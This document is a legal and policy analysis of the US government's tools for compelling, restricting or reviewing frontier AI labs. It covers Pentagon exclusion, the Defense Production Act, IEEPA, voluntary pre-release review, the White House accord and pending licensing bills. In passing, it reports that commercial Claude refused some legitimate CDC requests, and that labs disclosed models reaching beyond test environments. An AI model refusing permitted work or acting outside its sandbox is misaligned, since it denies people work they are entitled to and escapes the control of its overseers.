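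### What exclusion costs a commercial lab

The Pentagon's direct business with Anthropic is small relative to the company's size. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.2% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in early June. Exclusion would do much more damage to a lab that sold mainly to the government.

A company loses more when contractors also have to stop using its product. Anthropic told Lin that if all the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its Pentagon-related revenue, including sales to defense contractors. It also said its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means $2 billion to $5 billion, the loss would be about 4% to 11% of revenue at the June rate. Anthropic made the estimate to win an injunction, so it had no reason to keep the figure low.

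Some customers left before learning exactly what the ban covered. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defense agency. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the relationship. After the September ruling, the Law360 legal analysis *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider giving up Anthropic's products entirely, although the surviving designation does not require that.

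Events since March suggest that a lab can survive the narrower ban. The section 4713 designation has been in force the whole time, and the government cited Anthropic's revenue growth in the spring as evidence that the company had suffered no real stigma. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was blocking the other measures. The growth is therefore some evidence about the cost of losing defense work, but almost none about the effect of Hegseth's ban on all dealings with military contractors.

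Hegseth's ban could have threatened the whole company. It covered Anthropic's suppliers and partners as well as its customers, and its cloud partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all do business with the military. If they had fully complied, Anthropic would have lost much of its computing power and a large share of its sales. If the ban had been lawful, it would probably have hurt Anthropic more than a BIS denial order would, and its effect would have been closer to what happened to ZTE.

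## Compulsion under defense production and emergency powers laws

The Pentagon had asked for Claude without restrictions, and excluding Anthropic from defense work did not secure it. Three days before announcing the supply chain risk designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA), which might have secured it. The DPA gives the President power over domestic industry, including power to make a company fill government orders and hand over information. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President cut off dealings with foreigners. There is no public record of a court ruling on an order to a frontier developer under either law.

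### How a priority order works

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, during the Korean War. Its best-established power lets the President require a company to fill defense orders ahead of all others. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software and IT services. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system and writes the main rules for priority orders. It is also the bureau that might send a lab an export order.

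A priority order is rated either DO or DX. DX orders take priority over DO orders, and both take priority over ordinary business. The supplier generally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. If it accepts, it must put the same rating on its own purchases for the job, so its suppliers must also give the work priority.

For a hosted model, the scarce resource is computing power. If the military placed a rated order for Claude in a busy month, Anthropic would have to process military prompts first, and a bank's prompts might have to wait. The bank could not recover damages from Anthropic for the delay, because under 50 U.S.C. § 4557 nobody is liable for what results from complying with a DPA order, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

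The President can also make a company accept a defense contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. This allocation power is much less tested. The government used it to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that it has barely been used since.

Lately the administration has used the DPA mostly to spend money. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $1 billion fund that has paid for power lines and coal plants, with $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York. To release the money, the President formally found that gas capacity and grid equipment were critical to national defense. A President willing to make that finding could easily make a similar one about a frontier model.

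### Could the DPA remove a model's restrictions?

The restrictions Hegseth objected to existed only in the contract, so the Pentagon could have used the same model weights under a contract that did not mention surveillance or autonomous weapons. The government would call this the same product on different terms. Anthropic would answer that the limits are part of the service and that it does not offer Claude to anyone without them. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers both positions arguable.

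The choice between them matters because a BIS rule, 15 CFR § 700.13(c), lets a company reject a rated order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could try both grounds, but they apply only if Commerce has not directed otherwise, so the department could remove them. The government could also rely on the allocation power, which the President may use "upon such conditions" as seem necessary or appropriate. Rozenshtein thinks this broad language favors the government somewhat.

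Section 4557 forbids a company to impose different terms on rated orders than on comparable ones. A lab with one usage policy for everybody can also argue, then, that it treats the government like any other customer. Anthropic would find this harder to argue, because it had already given the military looser terms than the public.

Changing the contract might not be enough, because a model's training and built-in safeguards can also cause it to refuse requests. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. If the military ran into similar refusals and Anthropic would not help, the government might want to order the company to retrain the model.

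A retraining order would be much harder to defend. A retrained model looks like a new product, and Baker argues that if Congress had meant to make companies supply things they do not ordinarily make, it should have said so clearly. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, read the act more broadly. The government could point to the act's definition of "services", which includes developing critical technology. A lab would reply that courts expect clear authority for a power this large. It could also claim that its training choices are speech and that the order would compel it to express values it rejects, though the law on this is unsettled.

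An order to train a model would also be hard to enforce in practice. A judge can easily check whether a lab has handed over a file or opened an account, but not whether its engineers are trying hard to train a model they think is dangerous.

### The threat of February 2026

Hegseth told Amodei on February 24 that, instead of excluding Anthropic, the department could use the DPA to designate the company as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) described this as a threat to make Anthropic redesign Claude's safety architecture. The court record supports a narrower reading, since the negotiations were about contract terms.

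The threat drew criticism within a day. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Congress had not passed the DPA to give officials "tools to extort American companies" and warned that using the act this way would destroy bipartisan support for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The Associated Press reported in its explainer *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) that Anthropic was the last of its peers not to supply the military's new internal network.

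By February 27 the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favor of the supply chain designation, according to Lawfare. Officials have not explained why. They would have struggled to prove that they needed Claude, because Hegseth had told Amodei at the same meeting that the department had many other vendors.

The threat later hurt the government in court. Judge Lin wrote in her August ruling that a DPA order would have treated Anthropic as vital to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. She took this contradiction as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

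The government could answer that a supplier may be both indispensable and untrustworthy, and that a defense official would worry about depending on such a supplier. This answer would be more convincing if Hegseth had proposed to use Claude less. A DPA order would have kept Claude in military systems and removed limits on its use, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting its supplier of sabotage. Any lab that receives both threats should therefore keep careful notes of the meeting.

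### The power to demand information

Section 705 of the DPA lets the President require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. The U.S. Code's *§ 4555. Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* covers information needed to administer or enforce the act, including information for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. That purpose easily covers a question about a lab's computing capacity, but not a demand for every employee's messages about the President.

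President Biden used this power in a 2023 executive order to make AI companies report on their training activities, the results of their safety tests and their handling of model weights. In 2024 BIS proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule. Biden's use of the DPA makes it hard for a lab to argue that the act does not apply to AI at all, although no court ruled on whether that use was lawful.

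The act requires officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before using the power, and to make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. A lab that had already given the same test results to CAISI could object on that ground. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish the information it hands over unless the President decides that secrecy would harm national defense. An official who willfully leaks this information commits a crime.

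Section 705 may cover more than documents. It allows inspection of "premises or property", and a model is a company's property, so the government might claim a right to examine a model on the lab's own computers. But examining a model for an industrial study is different from using it for military work, and the text does not support taking a copy of the weights to run elsewhere.

### Small fines and court orders

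Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4513. Penalties*, a company that willfully disobeys a priority or allocation order faces a fine of up to $10,000, and an individual can also go to prison for up to a year. Willfully refusing to provide information under section 705 carries the same maximum. A general sentencing law, 18 U.S.C. § 3571, may allow a fine of $200,000 or more for a company convicted of this class of offense, though Anthropic was taking in $200,000 in a little over two minutes in early June.

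The government's better option is to ask a federal judge to order compliance. If the government shows that a company has violated the DPA or is about to, the judge must grant an injunction or other order without requiring a bond. A company that disobeys the order is in contempt of court, and the DPA's $10,000 limit on fines does not apply to contempt.

Contempt fines can grow quickly. In 2023, Twitter (now X) was three days late in obeying a search warrant for Donald Trump's account. The judge had set a fine of $50,000 for the first day, doubling every day, so Twitter had to pay $350,000. If it had still not complied, the total would have passed $1 billion on the fifteenth day. The warrant was unrelated to the DPA, but a judge enforcing a DPA order could set fines the same way, and could also jail an executive who was able to comply but refused.

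Going to court takes some control away from the government, because an independent judge would hear the lab's objections before any contempt fine began to run. BIS, by contrast, can issue a temporary denial order by itself. The DPA exempts its regulations from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment, but unlike ECRA, it does not exempt them from the act's rules on judicial review. A lab that wanted to sue first would therefore have an easier route than Anthropic had in June.

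Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher whom Rozenshtein cites, expected a company to comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order. That would work reasonably well in a dispute about contract terms, which a court could restore later, but badly for a demand for information, because the government would already have read it. A lab with a serious objection to a subpoena would do better to ask a court to narrow it before handing anything over.

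### When the act expires

As of December 5, 2026, the DPA is in force, but most of it expires on December 11. It had been due to lapse on September 30, but Congress postponed the expiration in a stopgap spending law (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026)). The President signed the law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

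If Congress lets the date pass, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, written about a lapse in 2025, explains that companies must still carry out contracts rated before the lapse and that agencies could arguably place new orders under some of them. Prosecutors could still bring charges over earlier violations.

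The power to demand information might continue after the act lapses. By its own wording, section 705 remains in force for two years after the act stops being in effect, but the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) does not list it among the sections exempt from the expiration date. A lab that received a subpoena after a lapse could ask a court to decide whether section 705 or the expiration provision controls. The list does include the protection for companies that comply with an invalid order, so that protection does not expire.

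The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), as a committee approved it in April, would renew the act and raise the maximum fine for disobeying a priority or allocation order to $100,000. It would also require the President to find that an order is "necessary" for national defense, where the current text allows "necessary or appropriate". This change could matter more to a lab than the higher fine. Hegseth might have been able to call unrestricted access to Claude appropriate, but he could hardly have called it necessary while touting other vendors.

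### What IEEPA allows

Under IEEPA, the President can block or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The President must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. President Obama declared one over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and later presidents have kept renewing it, so an order about a model that is good at hacking might not need a new declaration.

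IEEPA has a clear advantage over export law for an order to cut off foreign users, because the government would not have to prove that answering a prompt is an export. The statute covers transactions, and a subscription sold to an engineer in Toronto is a transaction with a foreign national wherever the model's weights are. The Treasury already uses IEEPA to restrict the supply of some cloud services to Russia.

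The main obstacle is IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, which bars the President from using the law to regulate, even indirectly, trade in things like publications, films and news. In 2020, two federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban the video app TikTok under IEEPA, partly because users were exchanging films, photographs and news, which the exemption covers. A lab would argue that its model's answers are informational materials too. The Harvard Law Review essay considers this arguable, but notes that Treasury's version of the exemption covers preexisting materials. The government could reasonably reply that an answer does not exist until somebody asks for it, an argument it could not make about TikTok users' videos.

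IEEPA's penalties are almost the same as ECRA's. The maximum civil fine for each violation is the greater of $377,700 (the $250,000 Congress set in 2007, adjusted for inflation) and twice the value of the transaction. A willful violation can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Before 2007, the maximum for both fines was $50,000, as the older text on OpenJurist shows. The unsettled question of how to count violations by an online service would matter just as much under IEEPA.

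In February 2026 the Supreme Court limited how broadly a President can read the statute. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court held that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them, and struck down the President's emergency tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine.

The ruling does little to protect a lab that the President orders to stop serving foreigners, because IEEPA expressly lets the President "prevent or prohibit" transactions. It would help much more if the government tried to use IEEPA to control a lab's American business. Officials might argue that the lab's foreign investors count as a foreign interest. But nearly every large company has foreign investors, so this reading would give the President emergency power over most of the economy, and the statute does not clearly grant that power.

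### Commerce's rules on foreign technology

Commerce also has rules on information and communications technology, based on IEEPA and Executive Order 13873 from 2019. They let the department prohibit or restrict deals involving technology from companies that a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia, owns, controls or can direct. In 2024 Commerce used the rules to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States.

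These rules protect American users from foreign suppliers, so they are a poor fit for the June order, which was meant to keep foreign users away from Anthropic, an American supplier that is not under a foreign adversary's control. The rules would fit better if an American developer built its product on a Chinese model or came under the control of a company subject to the Chinese government's direction. Such a developer would have good reason to obey, because violations carry IEEPA's penalties.

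### Which law fits which order

| Order | Best legal fit | Main weakness | Strength of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop serving foreign users | Export law for a fast order to one company; IEEPA for named countries or groups | Whether a prompt is an export; whether answers are informational materials | High: large fines per violation and up to 20 years in prison |
| Give us access to your model | DPA priority order | The lab may not supply that product, or not on those terms | Low until a judge orders compliance, then potentially very high |
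| Tell us what you have | DPA section 705 | The inquiry must serve the act's purposes | Low until a judge orders compliance, then potentially very high |

None of these laws provides a good legal basis for ordering a lab to stop serving Americans. The government might try to use the allocation power by claiming all of a lab's computing capacity for defense. But the President may not use that power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without finding that it is scarce and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met. Officials who want a model offline because it is dangerous are not trying to relieve a shortage.

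The second order in the table is easiest to defend when the model is already on sale and the government only wants priority over other customers. It is hardest to defend when a lab is still testing the model, because a company may reject an order for something it does not supply, and it does not yet supply the model to anyone. The DPA is therefore a doubtful way to enforce the requests for pre-release access that labs now receive.

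A demand for information is the most likely of the three to survive a legal challenge, because Congress wrote section 705 in broad terms and the lab would not have to build or change anything. It could also make a later order easier to write, because officials who know what a lab is training and what the model can do could name the model in an export letter before its release.

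## Voluntary model review, and the cost of refusing it

Officials who want to examine an unreleased model can ask the developer for access instead of starting with a DPA subpoena, and Executive Order 14409 set up a formal process for these requests. A developer that declines breaks no law and owes no fine, but it may lose things it wants from the government or receive a binding order.

### What the executive order provides

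In section 3 of the order, the President gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days from June 2, 2026, to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

The benchmark is a secret process for measuring how good a model is at cyber operations. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The definition considers only cyber capability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it even if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

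Under the framework, a developer can ask officials whether a model it is still building is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The partners are organizations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get a model early to strengthen their defenses. An unsigned draft of the order had set the period at 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

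The 30-day period ends at the release to partners, not the public release. Section 3 gives officials no power to decide on the public release, and under section 3(c) nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

That clause protects a developer less than it seems to, because it limits only how section 3 may be read, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Center for American Progress calls the June 12 export order a "stark contradiction" of the clause. The order did conflict with the clause's spirit, but Commerce was using its powers under ECRA, which the President had left intact. Section 5 also gives no one the right to enforce the executive order in court, so a lab could not sue the government solely for breaking the promise in section 3(c).

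Joining also carries risks, so a lab could have respectable reasons to refuse. The order provides for confidentiality and intellectual property protection, but the Congressional Research Service warns that participants may face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of their own attempts to break it. Federal computer systems would also accumulate sensitive details from several companies, making those systems a target for hackers.

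### The framework that officials will not publish

The 60 days ended on August 1 without any public confirmation that a framework existed. Two days later, five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Adam Schiff, wrote to the administration asking for answers, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. An official then told reporters that the framework was final (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the administration declined to release it. The Information reported that it was still refusing in early November.

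The public therefore knows little beyond the outline in the executive order. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists some of the missing details, including which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether a developer that joins may still share its models with foreign governments. The last question matters in practice to any lab that also lets the UK's AI Security Institute test its models.

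Some secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its tests, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and an adversary could learn which abilities worry the agency most. But officials could keep the tests secret and still publish a rough screen, based on computing power or general capability, so developers would know whether to expect a review. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes this.

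The secrecy also makes refusal riskier, because a developer that never approaches the government cannot find out in advance whether the NSA would consider its model covered. The NSA can still find out by testing the model like any other customer once it is on sale. The developer would then learn the answer after launch, when withdrawing the model would do the most damage.

### How GPT-5.6 reached the public

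OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 is the clearest example of a company agreeing to a government request. OpenAI showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. At the officials' request, it began on June 26 with a preview for a small group of partners, whose names it gave to the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. OpenAI also said it did not think such a process should become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

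On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, so the request had delayed the public release by at least 12 days. The framework did not exist yet, and officials were improvising. They used a power that the executive order does not mention, since section 3 has no stage for approving a public release.

Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline for about 18 days, only about a week longer than OpenAI's delay. But Anthropic's customers lost a model that some of them had already built into their work, whereas OpenAI's were waiting for one they had never used. A lab that expects pressure from officials anyway would rather face it before launch, which is a good reason to show them a model early even if the law does not require it.

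### What a lab risks by refusing

| Possible consequence | What officials would rely on | Has it happened to a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Export order | ECRA | Yes, to Anthropic in June 2026, after it left its models up despite an urgent request |
| Lost government contracts | Procurement law | Yes, to Anthropic in March 2026, after it refused a contract term |
| Delayed approval | Nothing, if the lab needs no approval; licensing rules, if it does | OpenAI waited for clearance that no known law required |
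| Exclusion from partner programs | The framework | No reported case |

An export order is the most serious of these, because defying it can lead to prison. A lab's refusal to let the government test its model is not a legal ground for such an order. Commerce would have to find a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, or use another part of the export rules. In practice, a refusal might still affect that finding, since officials who have not tested a model's safeguards can more easily claim to doubt them.

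Government business is likely to become more valuable as agencies adopt frontier models. Three days after signing the executive order, the President issued a national security memorandum directing defense and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency could require early access in its contracts, and a lab that refused would lose the work without the government having to find that it was a security risk.

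A lab doesn't need permission to release a model, so officials can delay a public release only for as long as the lab is willing to wait. But a lab that wants to install advanced chips in a foreign data center may need an export license, which Commerce could delay. Nobody has reported that Commerce has slowed a license to punish a developer for refusing a review. If it did, the company would have great trouble proving it, because licensing decisions are normally slow and confidential.

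The partner lists affect customers as well as developers. In section 2 of the executive order, the President told officials to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. A developer outside the framework could lose that business to rivals. Officials also help decide which organizations get a new model first, and without published criteria nobody can check their reasons. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which officials approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but an outsider could not detect it if it did.

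### Is this a licensing system?

Many people who follow AI policy, across political camps, think voluntary model review has become mandatory in practice. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes the voluntary testing program as de facto involuntary and cites Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Lee (2026) is titled *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*.

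The administration disagrees, and White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the executive order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". Its defenders can point out that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, that Commerce has never said it restricted a model because the developer stayed out of the framework, and that OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26 without breaking any known rule. Companies may also cooperate out of self-interest. Just Security notes that industries often accept voluntary rules for that reason, and that this order may strengthen both the White House and the companies that work with it.

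The critics are wrong in the strict sense, because a licensing law would make it illegal to release a model without permission, and releasing one without the government's approval is still legal. But they are right about how a sensible company now behaves, and on some points the informal system is worse for a lab than a license would be. A licensing agency would have to publish a standard, decide by a deadline and give reasons for a refusal that a court could review. OpenAI had none of these protections in June. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy", made through interventions in individual companies.

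Many of the same critics think the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the administration has created "the worst version" of licensing, arbitrary and after the fact, but Anthropic itself has argued that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

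The executive order may have brought a mandatory review system closer. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a workable mandatory regime would first need a government benchmark able to detect a dangerous threshold. If the NSA's benchmark works well, Congress could attach a legal duty to it fairly quickly.

### When pressure becomes unlawful

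Officials may try to persuade a company, and may warn it that they intend to enforce the law, but they may not threaten it to suppress speech. The leading case is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, urged insurers to reconsider their dealings with the National Rifle Association. The NRA alleged that she also met privately with executives of the insurance market Lloyd's and told them she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the alleged conduct, if proven, would violate the First Amendment.

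Judges in such cases ask whether an official conveyed a threat of government action to punish or suppress speech. They look at the official's words and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company understood the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

The evidence that the government threatened OpenAI over GPT-5.6 is mixed. The government's power was obvious, because Commerce had restricted Anthropic's models two weeks earlier, and Spencer Fane thinks the criminal penalties behind that order made the voluntary framework coercive in practice. But no official is publicly reported to have told OpenAI what would happen if it refused, and the company described its decision as part of an ongoing relationship with the government. A judge might decide that OpenAI inferred the risk of refusing from the news, without being threatened.

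A lab would also have to show that officials were targeting speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections regardless. Even if a court treated the release of a model as speech, officials would reply that they wanted a delay because the model could break into computers, not because of any opinion it expressed. That reply would probably succeed, based on the public record.

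It would fail if officials had asked OpenAI to change how GPT-5.6 answered questions about the President. The Center for American Progress worries that the administration could secretly make such demands as a condition of release, since the administration has already issued an executive order against "woke AI". Such a demand would be very close to *Vullo*. A threat to restrict a model because its developer had criticized the government would also be very close to *Vullo*, and would resemble the retaliation that Judge Lin found in the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

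A lab has fewer legal options outside the First Amendment. The Administrative Procedure Act generally lets a company challenge only a final decision with legal consequences, and a telephone request usually isn't one. Because the pressure is informal, it is hard to challenge in court as well as hard to predict.

Customers who lose access could sue instead. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Supreme Court rejected a suit by social media users because they could not show that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the platforms to remove their posts. Users of GPT-5.6 would have had better evidence, because Altman publicly blamed the change of plan on the government's request. They would still have had to show that officials violated their rights, and the broad launch in July would probably have ended the case.

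Winning damages is even harder. After *Vullo* returned to the lower court, that court dismissed the claim against Vullo in 2025 under qualified immunity, which protects officials from personal liability unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. Qualified immunity does not apply to injunctions, so a lab that sued early enough could ask for one, but it would be suing a government whose cooperation it needed for its next release.

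### The White House accord

The administration asked for something broader in September, after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments. On September 29 the President and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Official lists now name Musk's company as SpaceX.

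Under the one-page text, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls on what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that the controls work, an outside auditor should assess them independently, and a board committee should receive both sets of reports and see that problems get fixed.

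Under the accord, a company pays a third party to examine the company itself, whereas under Executive Order 14409 the government examines a model. The accord's signatories did not promise to show the results of their examinations to officials or the public.

For two months the promises had no dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the administration's AI task force met the companies on December 3 and set deadlines. Each company must form its internal team and hire its auditor by December 31. Reuters reported a deadline of January 31, 2027 for minimum standards on internal controls. The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the companies have to agree on standards for the controls the auditors are supposed to assess. Until the companies agree, auditors may have to use each company's own standards, which would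 make their findings hard to compare.

According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), companies face no penalty under the accord for missing a deadline. The signatories seem to expect different things from it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, the President's adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord leaves open turning its measures into law later.

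### Can anyone enforce a public promise?

The government could not easily sue a signatory for breach of contract, because the accord is a nonbinding statement and the companies received nothing definite in return. A company could still face legal trouble over what it tells people about keeping the promise.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. It has to show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. The claim can be about a voluntary program. For years the FTC brought cases against American firms that falsely claimed to belong to transatlantic data privacy programs, which no law required them to join.

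Suppose a lab has no outside auditor on January 1. If it admits this, the FTC has a weak case, because a company that meant to keep a promise and failed has not necessarily deceived anyone. The case is much stronger if the lab's website tells hospitals and banks that an independent auditor has approved its controls. The December deadlines help the FTC because anyone with access to the contracts can check whether a company hired an auditor by a given day, whereas a claim like "We take safety seriously" is too vague to disprove.

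A first offense would probably not cost much. The FTC usually obtains an order forbidding the deception, and if the company breaks that order, it can seek fines, currently up to $53,088 per violation. Facebook, now Meta, settled with the FTC over privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking the resulting order. The commission would first have to decide to pursue companies the President has praised for their "tremendous self-policing".

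States can act without the President's appointees. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a lab wrote the accord's outside audits into its published framework and then skipped them, it could owe California a penalty, even though skipping them carries no federal penalty.

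Investors have a separate claim if a company misleads them. Shareholders who sue for securities fraud generally must prove that a statement was false and important, that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Courts often find broad statements of principle too vague to support a claim. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had defrauded shareholders by promoting its ethics code while its chief executive was breaking it, because such codes express aspirations. Much of the accord is similarly written as a list of things companies should do.

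A specific false statement would be more dangerous. If a company told investors that its auditor had found no serious problems when the auditor had reported several, and the shares fell after the report leaked, the investors could have a good case. People who buy shares in a public offering have an easier route. If the offering documents contained an important false statement, they usually don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. That matters most to Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November. For a company of its size, a shareholder suit could easily cost more than any fine under the California law.

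None of this requires a company to keep its commitments. A lab that openly withdrew from the accord and corrected its earlier statements would face little risk from the FTC or its shareholders, but it would have to explain the decision to the President.

### Bills that would make refusal illegal

Several proposals in Congress would replace requests with legal requirements. The table includes the three that Hashim, Irwin and Ford identified as serious in December, along with an older Senate bill that specifies a daily fine.

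| Proposal | Main duty | Enforcer | Consequence of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Lori Trahan | Government evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | A new regulator in Commerce | The regulator could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act, from Sen. Adam Schiff | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | A new regulator in Commerce | No lawful release |
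| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Accept government evaluators inside the company; limit the growth of capabilities if told to | A new regulator in Commerce | Commerce could halt a model in an emergency |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal (2025) | Join a federal testing program and hand over code or weights on request | The Energy Department | No lawful deployment; at least $1 million a day |

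The MONITOR Act would most change the position of a lab that refuses review. Releasing a model without approval would itself be the violation, so the government would not have to prove that answering a prompt is an export or that any user was foreign. Officials could also keep a model from Americans, which none of the current laws clearly allows. The revised FRONTIER Act is milder. It would set no federal safety standard for a lab to break, and a lab's main legal risk would come from defying a decision to block a particular model.

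The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A company hacked by somebody else's model could then sue whether or not officials wanted to act, so enforcement would depend less on a lab's standing with the White House.

A minimum fine of $1 million a day would do little to deter a leading developer. It is less than 1% of Anthropic's daily revenue at the rate it was earning in early June. The same bill's ban on deployment is the stronger deterrent, because a court could enforce it with an injunction and punish defiance as contempt.

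The right to appeal deserves as much attention as the fines. Unless the final text contained an exemption like ECRA's, a lab could normally challenge a new regulator's blocking order under the Administrative Procedure Act. That would put it in a better position than Anthropic had in June. The Center for American Progress wants courts to be able to review any restriction on a model, whichever law the government uses. It describes the FRONTIER Act and another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with these issues.

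Congress could also make parts of the accord legally binding. According to Tech Policy Press, the proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require Commerce to notify congressional leaders after a report of a serious incident. If a statute required audits, missing a deadline would be a violation even if nobody could prove that the company had misled its customers.

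The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The companies' deadline for agreeing on minimum standards is four weeks later.

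## Precedents from encryption, satellite imagery, weapons data and nuclear technology

If Congress decides to license frontier models, it can copy older licensing systems. For decades, companies have needed federal permission to export encryption software, run an imaging satellite, share weapons designs or help a foreign nuclear program. These rules cover information and services, so they are a closer precedent for hosted models than the chip and hard drive rules that Seagate and Applied Materials broke. The government lost or abandoned some disputes over these rules.

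### Encryption: the software that had already spread

In the early 1990s the State Department classified strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it without a license was a crime. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, had written Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting messages. In June 1991 someone posted it to USENET, a network of online discussion groups, and copies soon reached other countries.

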